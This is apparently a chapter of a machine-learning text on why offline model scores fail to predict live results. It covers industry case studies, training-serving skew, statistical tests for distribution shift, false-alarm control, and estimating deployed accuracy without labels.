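One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one the user was viewing. Users clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but having so many options then put them off booking. The offline estimate of clicks could have been perfectly accurate, so the main fault was using clicks as the measure. The problem is also partly concept shift, because clicks that used to go with bookings no longer do once a model is optimized for clicks alone.

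Some people may find it unsettling when a site correctly guesses their next destination. If they book less often as a result, the model has changed the odds of a booking, a model-induced shift like those in the previous section. Historical data contain only reactions to earlier, less accurate predictions. But if the offline test checks only whether the model guesses the destination, and it still does, the problem is again the measure, which leaves out whether people book.

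The 23 comparisons cannot show how much each of these factors contributed. They also relate gains on two different measures, so they do not show whether the models' live AUC matched their offline AUC.

### One model, five trade-offs at OTTO

Comparing offline and live results usually means building and running many models. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, avoided this at the German online shop OTTO by training one model to predict both which item a visitor clicks next and whether the visitor then orders it. During training, they varied the weight on each objective at random and gave the weights to the model as an input, so they could change the balance in live use without training another model.

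They split the shop's users at random into five equal groups and served each group with a different balance for two weeks in 2024. Each group received about 5.3 million recommendations. Beforehand, they had scored the same five settings on later data than the model had trained on, using two measures:

- Recall@20 is the share of clicked items that the model ranked in its top 20.
- Order density, or OD@20, is the share of those correctly ranked items that the visitor went on to order.

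Multiplying the two gives the share of all test clicks that were both in the top 20 and followed by an order. The table shows how the live outcomes changed when each offline measure rose by 1%.

| Offline measure | Live outcome | Change in outcome | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Clicks per recommendation | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| OD@20 | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
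| Recall@20 × OD@20 | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

At OTTO, settings with higher recall brought more clicks but slightly fewer orders per click. The extra clicks outweighed the loss, so favouring recall increased sales. A team that looked only at orders per click would have chosen lower recall.

The result is encouraging, but all five versions lie along one trade-off, where recall rises as order density falls. Any measure that rose steadily along that trade-off would also have predicted clicks, so the experiment does not show that a differently built recommender with higher recall would get more clicks. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat 26.5 million recommendations as independent even though many went to the same people.

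Other studies suggest that the relation between offline and online results depends on what a team measures and where the model sits in the system. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) compared offline scores with advertising revenue in A/B tests. The correlation was generally higher for the pre-ranking stage, which narrows a set of candidate advertisements, than for the matching stage, which finds them. The study links this to the use of several parallel routes for finding candidates, because a change to a minor route may hardly affect what people see.

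*Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* (2018) found that offline measures of the same type, such as those of ranking quality, agreed closely, while measures of different types agreed much less. High scores on several similar measures are therefore little better evidence than a high score on one. The paper also cites work by Garcin and colleagues on news recommendation, in which the best methods ranked in a different order offline than live.

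*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline scores with live outcomes in two phases for a tool that suggests edits to programmers. With only a handful of live experiments, it could establish little about how the two are related. The 95% interval for the rank correlation between one offline score and the number of suggestions people dismissed ran from −0.95 to −0.09 in one phase and from −0.92 to 0.34 in the other. Another association changed sign between phases. The paper treats its results as hypotheses about particular outcomes, not as proof that the offline ranking is valid.

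### Only the offline winners get a live trial

All this evidence shares a weakness. Services use offline scores to decide which models to try on real users, so the models in a live trial tend to have similar, high scores. This narrow range weakens the correlation between offline scores and live results, even if the scores are useful for sorting the full set of candidates.

A standard formula shows the size of the effect. Suppose offline and live gains follow a joint normal distribution across all candidates, with correlation ρ, and selection shrinks the standard deviation of the offline gains to a fraction u of its original size. Among the models that reach a trial, the correlation is

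ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

If a team runs live trials only on the top tenth of candidates by offline score, the standard deviation of offline scores among those tested is about 0.41 times that of all candidates. A correlation of 0.5 between offline and live results across all candidates then falls to 0.23 among those tested, and the team would need about 145 live trials for an 80% chance of detecting it.

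A correlation of 0.23 is inside the interval for Booking.com's comparisons, so the result is compatible with offline scores working fairly well as a first filter. But a correlation of 0.7 would fall only to 0.37, which is outside the interval. Selection at Booking.com was also probably less strict than in this example, because some models reached a trial without a better offline score. The result is therefore evidence against a very close relation between offline scores and live results.

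The way a team selects models for live trials can reverse the correlation between offline scores and live performance. Suppose a team tries a model only if it has a high offline score or the engineers have some other strong reason to believe in it. Any low scorers in the trial were then chosen for those other reasons. If the reasons are sound, the low scorers may do better live than the high scorers, even though models with higher offline scores tend to do better live among all the candidates.

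Testing some low scorers live, as suggested earlier, would help here too, and Wilm and Normann offer a controlled way to do it. They add an artificial objective that pushes the model towards treating every item as equally likely, which lets a team set how much worse the recommendations get for each group. This widens the range of offline scores, but some users get recommendations that the team expects to be worse.

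### When the live model receives different inputs

The software around the model can also make an offline gain disappear. Suppose the transport app's model uses a count of each user's visits to each stop that day. In the stored data, a nightly job fills in the final count, so the count recorded for a 9 a.m. trip already includes the visit to that trip's destination. The model learns to rely on the count and scores well offline, but in live use the count is still zero at 9 a.m.

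Engineers call such mismatches training-serving skew. They fit the broad definition of distribution shift because the stored inputs have a different distribution from the live ones, even though people's travel patterns have not changed. Correcting the feature would help, but reweighting the test cases would not. A global temporal split does not prevent the problem either, because even if every training trip precedes the cut-off date, each row can still contain information that arrived after the moment of prediction.

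Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *USDB* that at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, they frequently saw models whose AUC improved significantly offline but whose results got worse in A/B tests. They name differences between the user histories in training and in live use as a primary cause. They report this from experience, without figures for particular models, so their account does not show how much of the loss came from these differences.

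Late events are one source of the mismatch. A report that someone watched a long video may reach the system minutes or hours afterwards. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a user takes actions at times 2 to 8, but the reports of actions 4 and 5 are late, so the live model makes its recommendation using only actions 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. The training system later selects all the actions from times 2 to 8, including 4 and 5, so it trains and tests on a history that the live model never had.

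The simplest way to keep a record of what the live model saw is to save its full input each time it makes a prediction. That became too expensive at ByteDance as the user histories its models used grew from 50 actions in 2023 to 100,000 in 2025. Its system now saves only the most recent part of each history and rebuilds the rest from stored data. It records when each action happened and numbers the actions in order of arrival, so the rebuilt history can leave out any that arrived after the last one the live model saw.

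The same rule has to apply to values that change. If the system had recorded two units of watch time when it made the prediction and five later, the training row should contain two.

### How LinkedIn compared the two pipelines

In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) took sessions that the live system had already scored, scored them again offline, and compared the scores. The same model should give the same session the same scores both times. The comparison exposed numerous bugs in the live software, and fixing them narrowed the gap between offline and live results.

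Many of the bugs came from features that the two systems computed differently. The old ranking model had used the same Java code to prepare inputs offline and live. The new model used different software, so the team had to rebuild that shared step.

Another fault lay in the training data for LinkedIn's model, which reads a member's past posts and reactions in order. Several of these may come from the same session. Someone who spends more than 15 seconds on one post is more likely to do so on the next, so the model learned during training to use reactions from earlier in the session. Those reactions do not exist yet when the model ranks a session's posts live. Shuffling the posts within each session fixed the resulting overfitting. Hiding the session's other posts from the model also worked but slowed training.

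To save computation, LinkedIn trains on only a tenth of the posts that members did not click. Hertel and colleagues also found that testing on a sample reduced in the same way inflated the offline AUC and weakened its agreement with live results, so they test on the full data.

Dropping negative cases purely at random leaves the AUC unchanged on average, because the AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. But LinkedIn's rule depends on clicks, while one of the company's main goals is to predict who will linger over a post. The rule would therefore also drop people who lingered without clicking. If they are harder to predict than people who clicked, leaving them out makes the test easier.

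Offline gains can fail to carry over to live use even after the pipeline is fixed. Before the new model, LinkedIn tried a ranker based on a large language model, which looked promising in early offline tests but never beat the existing system live. The ranker did well on posts from outside a member's network but poorly on posts from inside it, because a text prompt could not easily express how close two members were. As with Models A and B, its overall result depended on the mix of the two kinds of post.

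### Shadow running and staged release

A team can look for these causes one at a time before exposing many users to a new model. In shadow running, the service sends each live request to both the old and new models but shows users only the old model's results. It stores the new model's inputs and scores so the team can compare the scores with offline scores for the same requests, as LinkedIn did for its live sessions.

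A shadow run can also measure accuracy on some tasks. The transport app's users travel to the same places whichever model is running in the background, so the team can wait for each trip to end and then calculate the new model's accuracy. That figure reflects the effects of any covariate or concept shift up to that day. But a recommender's shadow run, like an old log, contains no clicks on items that only the new model would have shown.

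A shadow run also shows whether the new model is slower. Bernardi and colleagues found that when Booking.com artificially slowed its site by about 30%, conversions fell by about 0.5%. A more accurate model could reduce conversions by as much if it takes longer to respond, and an accuracy score doesn't measure response time.

In a staged release, the service shows the new model's recommendations to a small random share of users and raises the share if nothing goes wrong. This is the first time users can react to the new recommendations. Starting small limits the harm from a serious fault, but the first stage includes too few users to reveal a modest loss. If a shop has a million visitors a day and gives 1% of them the new model for a week, it can reliably detect only a change of about 7% or more in purchases. Detecting smaller changes requires a full A/B test.

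| Step | Causes of a gap it can reveal | Causes it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test on recent data | Shifts that had already happened when the data ended | Pipeline faults, later shifts, users' reactions |
| Shadow run | Pipeline faults, slow responses, shifts in current inputs, and lost accuracy where answers do not depend on the model | Users' reactions to new recommendations |
| Small staged release | Serious faults and strong reactions | Modest losses, effects that need many users |
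| Full A/B test | Modest gains or losses in the chosen outcome, including those from a poor proxy | Later shifts, effects that spread between the groups |

Some effects appear only when most people use the new model. If only 1% of drivers receive a forecast of a clear road, for instance, they will not fill the road. A recommender in a small trial may also train mainly on data from the old system, so it will behave differently once it trains on responses to its own suggestions.

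Averages can hide differences between users at every stage of evaluation. LinkedIn's new model raised the time members spent on the feed by 2.10% overall, but by 2.38% among daily users and 0.82% among monthly users, with no significant change among new members. If the share of new members grew, the average gain would probably shrink. A service can track such changes after launch by keeping a small random group on the old system, though that group would get the recommendations that did worse in the trial.

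## Detecting that the data have changed

The transport team learns each correct destination when the trip ends, so it can track its model's accuracy daily. Other teams wait much longer for the answers or never get them. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, give the example of online shops, where notices of returned orders are sparse. These teams can still compare the inputs their models receive now with those in their test data, and look for a difference too large to be due to chance.

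The team first chooses a reference sample and a window of recent cases. It reduces each case to a few numbers, such as the hour of a trip or the user's number of earlier trips. It then runs a two-sample test, which gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. If it runs several tests at once, it sets a stricter threshold for each. Finally, it decides whether the result calls for action.

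The reference should be data that the model did not train on. Models are usually more confident on their training examples, so their outputs on those examples would differ from their outputs on new cases even without a shift.

### Four ways to compare two samples

**Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.** This test compares one numerical feature at a time. Let Fₛ(z) be the share of reference cases with a value of z or less, and Fₜ(z) the same share in the recent window. The test uses the largest gap between them:

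D = max |Fₛ(z) − Fₜ(z)|.

Suppose 40% of last year's trips were shorter than three kilometres, compared with 48% this week, and the gap is smaller at every other distance cutoff. D, the largest gap, is then 0.08. With 1,000 trips in each sample, D would exceed 0.061 only 5% of the time if the distribution had not changed, so the difference is significant at the 5% level if the team tests nothing else.

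But if 32 independent features each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the 32 tests, giving each feature a threshold of about 0.0016. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, even if the features are related. D now has to exceed 0.085, so the change in trip length no longer raises an alarm.

**Chi-squared test.** For categories, such as the classes a model predicts, the team can compare counts:

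X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

O is the count of a category in one sample, and E is the count expected if both samples had the same proportions. Suppose the app predicted "home" for 500 of 1,000 reference trips, "work" for 300 and "elsewhere" for 200, and this week's counts are 450, 270 and 280. The expected counts in each sample are 475, 285 and 240, so X² is 17.5, above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for three categories.

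**Maximum mean discrepancy.** Testing features separately can miss changes in how they go together. If students used to travel in the morning and pensioners in the afternoon, and the two groups swapped, the distributions of age and hour would both stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases, using a similarity that is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

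k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ).

The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The statistic is

MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the window − 2 × average k between them.

The test statistic is close to zero if the two samples come from the same distribution. To find the p-value, the team pools the cases, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizs, and recalculates the statistic, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the 1,000 random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.01. The method compares every pair of cases, so ten times as many cases take about 100 times as long.

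The team can also train a **domain classifier** to tell old cases from new ones. They take equal numbers of each, train the classifier on half of them, and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so on 1,000 held-out cases it would get 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15.8. A score of 560 is 60/15.8 = 3.8 standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

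The same kind of classifier supplies importance weights. The cases it most confidently labels as new are examples of what has changed. Its accuracy also indicates the size of the shift. If the best possible classifier has accuracy a, the total variation distance is 2a − 1. An accuracy of 56% therefore suggests a distance of at least 0.12, and a better classifier might reveal a larger one. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar classifier-based measure for road tests of automated vehicles.

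### Detection rates in *Failing Loudly*

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They altered the test data by adding noise, by rotating, shifting and zooming the images, by making small changes designed to fool a classifier, or by removing images of one class. Most alterations came in several strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They gave the tests between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered data and repeated everything on five random splits.

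They also varied how they reduced each image to a few numbers. The table shows how often five of the combinations detected a shift at the 5% level, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

| What the test compared | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output probabilities (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
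| The model's predicted class (chi-squared) | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old against new images (domain classifier) | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| 32 numbers from an untrained network (MMD) | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

The best method overall was to test the probabilities that an ordinary image classifier gave to each of the ten classes. It probably did well partly because it tested only ten numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.000016 for each pixel value but 0.005 for each probability. The small number of tests cannot be the whole explanation, because other methods that used only 32 numbers did worse. A trained classifier also responds to the features that distinguish the classes, so a change in those features is likely to change its outputs. For example, it may still label a rotated 7 as "7" but with a probability of 60% instead of 99%. A test of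 the predicted class alone would miss that change, which would explain why the probabilities worked better.

The average detection rates combine very different results for different shifts. With 1,000 images, the test on output probabilities detected the strongest noise 87% of the time and the weakest 10% of the time. It detected the removal of images from one class in 40% of trials with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. The rates in the table depend on which shifts the researchers simulated, so they may not apply to a team's own data.

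Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. Their detection rates for three of the tests differed from the originals by about three to five percentage points on average. They did not repeat the test on output probabilities.

### Black box shift detection

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, had already given a theoretical reason to test a model's outputs. Under label shift, the inputs that go with each answer stay the same, so the model also treats each kind of case as it did before. If ŷ is the predicted class, then

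pₜ(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) pₜ(y),

where the sum runs over the true classes y. The probabilities p(ŷ|y) come from the model's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for cases of each true class.

Suppose a phone's model predicts "bus" for 90% of bus trips and 20% of car trips. When bus and car trips are equally common, it predicts "bus" 55% of the time. If a strike cuts buses to one trip in five, it predicts "bus" for 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34% of trips. The team can detect this drop without knowing the correct answers. It can also calculate the new share of bus trips as (34 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 20%.

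The method requires an invertible confusion matrix, meaning that different mixes of true classes always produce different mixes of predictions. If the model predicted "bus" for 60% of bus trips and 60% of car trips, it would predict "bus" 60% of the time whatever the mix of trips, so the strike would not change its mix of predictions. Every class in the new data must also occur in the old data.

An alarm can still be correct when the label shift assumption is wrong, because the distribution of a fixed model's outputs can change only if the distribution of its inputs does. *Failing Loudly* found that testing outputs worked well even for shifts that broke the assumption. But the estimated share of buses would be unreliable if the assumption failed, for instance because emptier buses rattled differently.

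### Scoring unfamiliar traffic scenes

An automated car may have to slow down as soon as it meets an unfamiliar situation, so it needs a score for each scene and cannot wait for a whole window of data. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, developed such a score for models that predict the paths of nearby vehicles. They could not use the model's prediction error because nobody knows the correct path until the vehicle has driven it.

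They used the recent past instead. They split each observed path in half and trained an additional network to predict the second half from the first. This network works from the original model's internal representation of the scene and leaves the original model unchanged. In a new scene, they calculate the loss L of this prediction, and then the size of its gradient with respect to h, the numbers that enter the additional network's last layer:

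S = ‖∇ₕL‖.

A large score means that a small change in h would change the loss a lot. De Vita and colleagues expected large scores to be more common in scenes unlike the training data.

They tested the score on two sets of recorded driving, Shifts and Argoverse, and in a simulator. The Shifts data came from Moscow and other cities. With Argoverse, they removed right turns, left turns or fast driving before training and treated the removed cases as unfamiliar. In the simulator, they trained the detector on 10,000 trips without collisions, then scored 1,000 safe trips and 1,000 that ended in a collision, using the score from one second before impact. The table shows the AUC, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar scene or coming collision gets a higher score than a normal case.

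| Test | Gradient score | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts: new cities and weather | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Argoverse: right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Argoverse: left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| Argoverse: fast driving | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Simulator: merging | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Simulator: intersection | 96.1% | 67.9% |
| Simulator: roundabout | 95.8% | 91.1% |

On the Shifts data, the loss alone reached an AUC of only 51%, so almost all the useful information came from the gradient. The Argoverse results are less dependable because they varied more between runs, and unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than familiar ones. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so many examples. A team using the detector would have to decide in advance whether to treat large or small gradients as suspicious.

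An AUC of 71% is also too low to rely on for a single scene, but the scores could still be useful when pooled over a window of recent scenes. If all the recent scenes came from the new conditions, a rank-based two-sample test would need about 35 independent scenes from each period to find a difference of three standard deviations. Scenes from the same drive resemble each other, so a team would need more than that.

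### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

Suppose the employer's move is the only change, and the app's inputs are the starting point and the time. Model A's accuracy falls, but people still open the app in the same places at the same hours. A domain classifier would be right half the time, however many cases it had. Tests on the model's outputs would also miss the change, because the same inputs produce the same predictions.

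Pullu and colleagues tested shift detectors on 20 artificial data streams in which the relation between inputs and classes changed but the distribution of inputs did not. Six common single-feature tests detected nothing in four of the five families of streams, and succeeded in the fifth only because of an accidental change in how the software generated the data. Kernel and projection tests detected the shift in every family, but they needed the correct classes as well as the inputs.

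The paper recommends including either outcomes or predictions in such tests. Only outcomes can reveal a pure concept shift, because a fixed model's predictions add no information beyond its inputs.

Many real concept shifts eventually affect the inputs. If the app also uses each person's recent trips, those trips will include the new office within days. A test might then detect the shift, but the model will already have been making mistakes.

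### A significant shift may be harmless

With enough data, a test can detect differences too small to matter. Consider a classifier that tries to tell training cases from real-use cases, tested on 100,000 held-out cases, half from each source. Guessing would get 50,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of 158, so a classifier that gets 50,500 right (50.5%) is 3.2 standard deviations above chance. If no classifier can beat 50.5%, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.01, and under covariate shift the accuracy of the model being evaluated can't have changed by more than one percentage point.

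Even a larger shift may do no harm. Model A's accuracy rises to 95% if all the newcomers leave, but falls to 88% if their share of trips doubles from 10% to 20%. The best domain classifier would be right 55% of the time in both cases, so the team cannot tell from its score which has happened.

In a real example from *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues took COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects, and used views from one side as the reference and views from the other side as the new data. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They even found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but that did not seem to harm accuracy either.

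Large collections of real data nearly always contain such differences. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026) compared two years of computer-network traffic for 3,541 entities. Between 63.8% and 82.6% of them had changed significantly, depending on the measure.

A harmful shift can also be too small to be statistically significant. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained a program to control the traffic lights at a junction in Utah and tested it in simulation. They measured shift by comparing how vehicles were divided among eight groups of movements, such as left turns from one road. On average, each increase of 0.02 in their distance measure raised travel time by 42%. The training hour had 3,978 vehicles. For two samples of that size, the usual 5% threshold for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is about 0.03, so a distance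 of 0.02 would not have been significant.

*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) proposes testing whether two distributions are close enough instead of identical. This would prevent alarms over trivial differences, but the test still wouldn't distinguish a drop in newcomers from a rise. To find out whether a shift is harmful, a team needs some correct answers or a method that estimates accuracy without them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest obtaining correct answers for the cases that the domain classifier most confidently labels as new, and checking the model on those. In their experiments, this required answers for 0.1% to 1% of the cases.

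### Daily and weekly cycles

If the reference covers a whole year and the recent window covers only Saturday, a test will raise an alarm every weekend. The usual solution is to compare each Saturday with earlier Saturdays. In a study of California road traffic, *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) calculates the normal range for each week from similar weeks. It compares Presidents' Day only with earlier Presidents' Days or other holiday Mondays.

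The length of the window matters for the same reason. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) looked for leaks in water networks by testing for changes in sensor readings. With one-day windows, the tests signalled a change at weekends. With windows of two weeks or more, seasonal changes had a stronger effect than the leak. A window of exactly one week contains each day of the week once and is short enough to limit the effect of the seasons.

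When data follow a yearly cycle, the reference data have to come from the same season. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, studied a business marketplace that flagged customers whose spending was likely to decline. Its definition of decline compared six months of spending with the six months before. Comparing each period with the same months a year earlier instead cut the list of flagged customers from 119 to 79. A shift detector that compares adjacent seasons would also mistake seasonal changes for lasting ones, although the system in this study classified customers and did not test for shift. The correction needs an extra year of data, and it can miss a customer whose spending fell earlier and then stabilised.

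Even a predictable cycle can hurt performance. Tonguz and Taschin trained their traffic-light program only on the hour from 7 to 8 a.m. When they tested it on traffic from 5 to 6 p.m. the same day, the average travel time rose from 74 to 635 seconds, partly because there were more vehicles. Comparing that evening with earlier evenings would have hidden the problem. Reference data from the same point in the cycle are appropriate only if the team has tested the model under the conditions at that point.

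### Choosing the window length

A longer window makes small shifts easier to detect, provided the shift affects the whole window. To have an 80% chance of raising an alarm at the 5% significance level, a domain classifier needs about 620 held-out cases if it is right 55% of the time, and about 15,500 if it is right 51% of the time.

But a long window dilutes a recent change. Suppose newcomers suddenly rise from 10% to 50% of trips. In a window covering only the first day of the change, the best classifier is right 70% of the time. If the window also includes the nine days before, it is right only 52% of the time. The team then needs about 100 times as many cases to detect the shift, but the longer window provides only ten times as many. A team can run a short window for sudden breaks and a long one for gradual drift, correcting for the additional test.

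Choosing a reference involves a similar compromise. If each week is compared with the week before, seasonal changes will seldom raise an alarm, but neither will a slow drift that adds up over a year. A fixed reference can reveal slow drift but becomes less relevant as the seasons change.

### False alarms in daily monitoring

A team that runs one test a day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Some teams therefore use two thresholds. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) describes detectors that give a warning at two standard deviations and an alarm at three. A daily test would produce about one false alarm a year at the higher threshold, but stricter thresholds also take longer to detect real shifts.

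Some newer methods keep the probability of a false alarm below a set level however long the monitoring runs. *What Changed?* (2026) notes that its guarantee covers only the time until the next alarm, because the monitor then restarts with a new reference. To limit false alarms over the system's whole life, the team has to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the periods between restarts, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on.

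Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms over 30 simulated days by drawing each day's cases from the reference data itself. The worst results came from the population stability index (PSI), which is common in banking. It divides a feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ/bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares in the new and old data. With the usual alarm threshold of 0.2 and 50 cases a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it did so on an average of 1.6 days, and with more than 250 almost never. With ten bins and a large reference, sampling noise alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. A threshold of 0.2 is therefore far too low for small samples.

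The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised false alarms on an average of less than half a day per month. Singh credits the Bonferroni correction with reducing false alarms, but the published results are identical with and without it. With 14 independent features and no correction, the test would have raised false alarms on about 15 days in 30, so the "uncorrected" tests probably included a correction too. A low false-alarm rate is of little value if a detector misses real shifts. When Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the affected days, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) raised an alarm on none.

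Pullu and colleagues tested five detectors on 137.5 million rows from the table behind a recommender at Trendyol, a Turkish online shop. They added an artificial yes-or-no label, changed its relation to the other columns partway through, and compared 50 successive windows with a fixed reference. Three of the five detectors raised an alarm in nearly every window, whether or not it contained the change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reacted mainly to columns of identification numbers, which differed from the reference in every window. The gap in those columns was about 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the label the researchers had altered.

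A faster version of MMD did better after the researchers set its threshold using 29 windows without the artificial change. When the change was large, it detected an average of 80.4% of the affected windows and raised false alarms in 3.2% of the unaffected ones. The false-alarm rate is biased somewhat low, because some of the unaffected windows were also used to set the threshold. When the change affected fewer than 0.6% of labels, the test never detected it.

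Setting the threshold from past windows is still sensible, because it allows for ordinary variation between days and for repeated trips by the same people, which standard formulas leave out. The past windows need to cover all normal conditions, including weekends and holidays.

Uber's *D3* (2023) describes a system with more than 100,000 monitors, each tracking a figure such as the share of missing values in one column. If every monitor had a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, engineers would receive about 5,000 false alarms a day. To limit them, the system forecasts a normal range for each figure, allowing for trends and seasonal patterns, and raises an alarm only when the figure falls outside limits wider than that range. It also switches off alarms for figures that are too erratic to forecast.

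Uber built its data monitoring system after an experiment in the app recorded fares differently, which caused part of the fare data to go missing from 10% of sessions in major US cities. Nobody noticed for 45 days. The company reports that it now detects such faults in two days on average. To find local faults sooner, it monitors cities separately, although the smaller samples increase the risk of false alarms. Each newly monitored dataset starts with 90 days of history, which is enough to learn a weekly cycle but not a yearly one, so the first summer holidays could set off false alarms.

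## Estimating deployed accuracy when labels are missing, few or late

A shift detector can show that a model's inputs have changed, but a team deciding whether to retrain or withdraw the model needs to know its current accuracy. The team can measure this directly if it has correct answers, or labels, for recent cases. Without them, it has labelled source data, unlabelled inputs from real use, and the model's outputs on both. It can estimate accuracy from these only if it makes an assumption about the shift.

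### What unlabelled data cannot settle

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit on every method that uses no target labels. Suppose a team knows the source distribution pₛ(x, y) and the distribution of target inputs pₜ(x) exactly. It can identify the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge and the team's assumptions leave only one possible relation from input to answer, pₜ(y|x). In general, estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the target.

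A team can estimate deployed accuracy without new labels if it assumes covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the labels doesn't. This requires every target input to also occur in the source. The team can instead assume label shift, where the class frequencies change but the inputs within each class look the same, and work out the new frequencies from the unlabeled inputs. In both cases, it can then use importance weights to correct the offline estimate. But the two assumptions can give very different estimates on the same data.

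In the earlier example, a phone tells buses from cars by their rattle. Buses and cars are equally common in the source data, where 30% of bus trips and 10% of car trips rattle. A simple model that predicts "bus" when there is a rattle and "car" otherwise is right on 60% of these trips. In real use, the share of trips with a rattle falls from 20% to 14%.

Under covariate shift, a rattling trip still has a 75% chance of being on a bus and a quiet trip has a 56.25% chance of being in a car, so the model's accuracy is 0.14 × 75% + 0.86 × 56.25% = 59%. Under label shift, buses must have fallen to 20% of trips, so accuracy is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 90% = 78%. The unlabelled data would look the same in both cases, so collecting more of it would not help the team choose between 59% and 78%.

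Garg and colleagues give an example with two classes whose inputs follow overlapping bell curves, where the mix of the two curves changes. Covariate shift and label shift then generally imply different errors for a classifier. The paper states that this holds for every classifier, but the errors coincide if the classes are equally common in the source and the classifier's cut-off is halfway between the curves.

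### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues also proposed a simple estimate called average thresholded confidence (ATC). A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled validation cases from the source. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence level below which 10% of the validation cases fall. Suppose it is 0.62.
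3. Find the share of unlabelled deployment cases with a confidence below 0.62. If it is 18%, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

The method can estimate accuracy correctly even if some answers below the threshold are right. Among 1,000 validation cases, the 100 below the threshold might include 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones, with another 40 wrong answers above it. The estimate of 100 errors is correct because the 40 right answers below the threshold offset the 40 wrong answers above it. In deployment, the estimate remains correct only if these two groups are still equal in size.

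A pure concept shift can change the model's accuracy without changing the estimate. The inputs stay the same, so the model's confidence levels do too, and 10% of cases still fall below 0.62. The estimate stays at 90% even if the true accuracy drops to 70% or zero.

ATC has an advantage over simply averaging the model's confidence. Many models are overconfident, so a model that is right 90% of the time may have an average confidence of 97%. ATC is constructed to match the model's accuracy on the validation data, however the confidence scores are scaled.

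Garg and colleagues compared the methods on photographs, satellite images and product reviews. The next table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after they adjusted each model's confidence to fit the validation data. "Confidence change" is source accuracy minus the fall in average confidence. "Two-model disagreement" trains the same model twice with different random settings and estimates the error as the share of target cases on which the two disagree. The ATC column uses entropy, which depends on all the class probabilities, instead of the highest probability alone.

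| Test data | Average confidence | Confidence change | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
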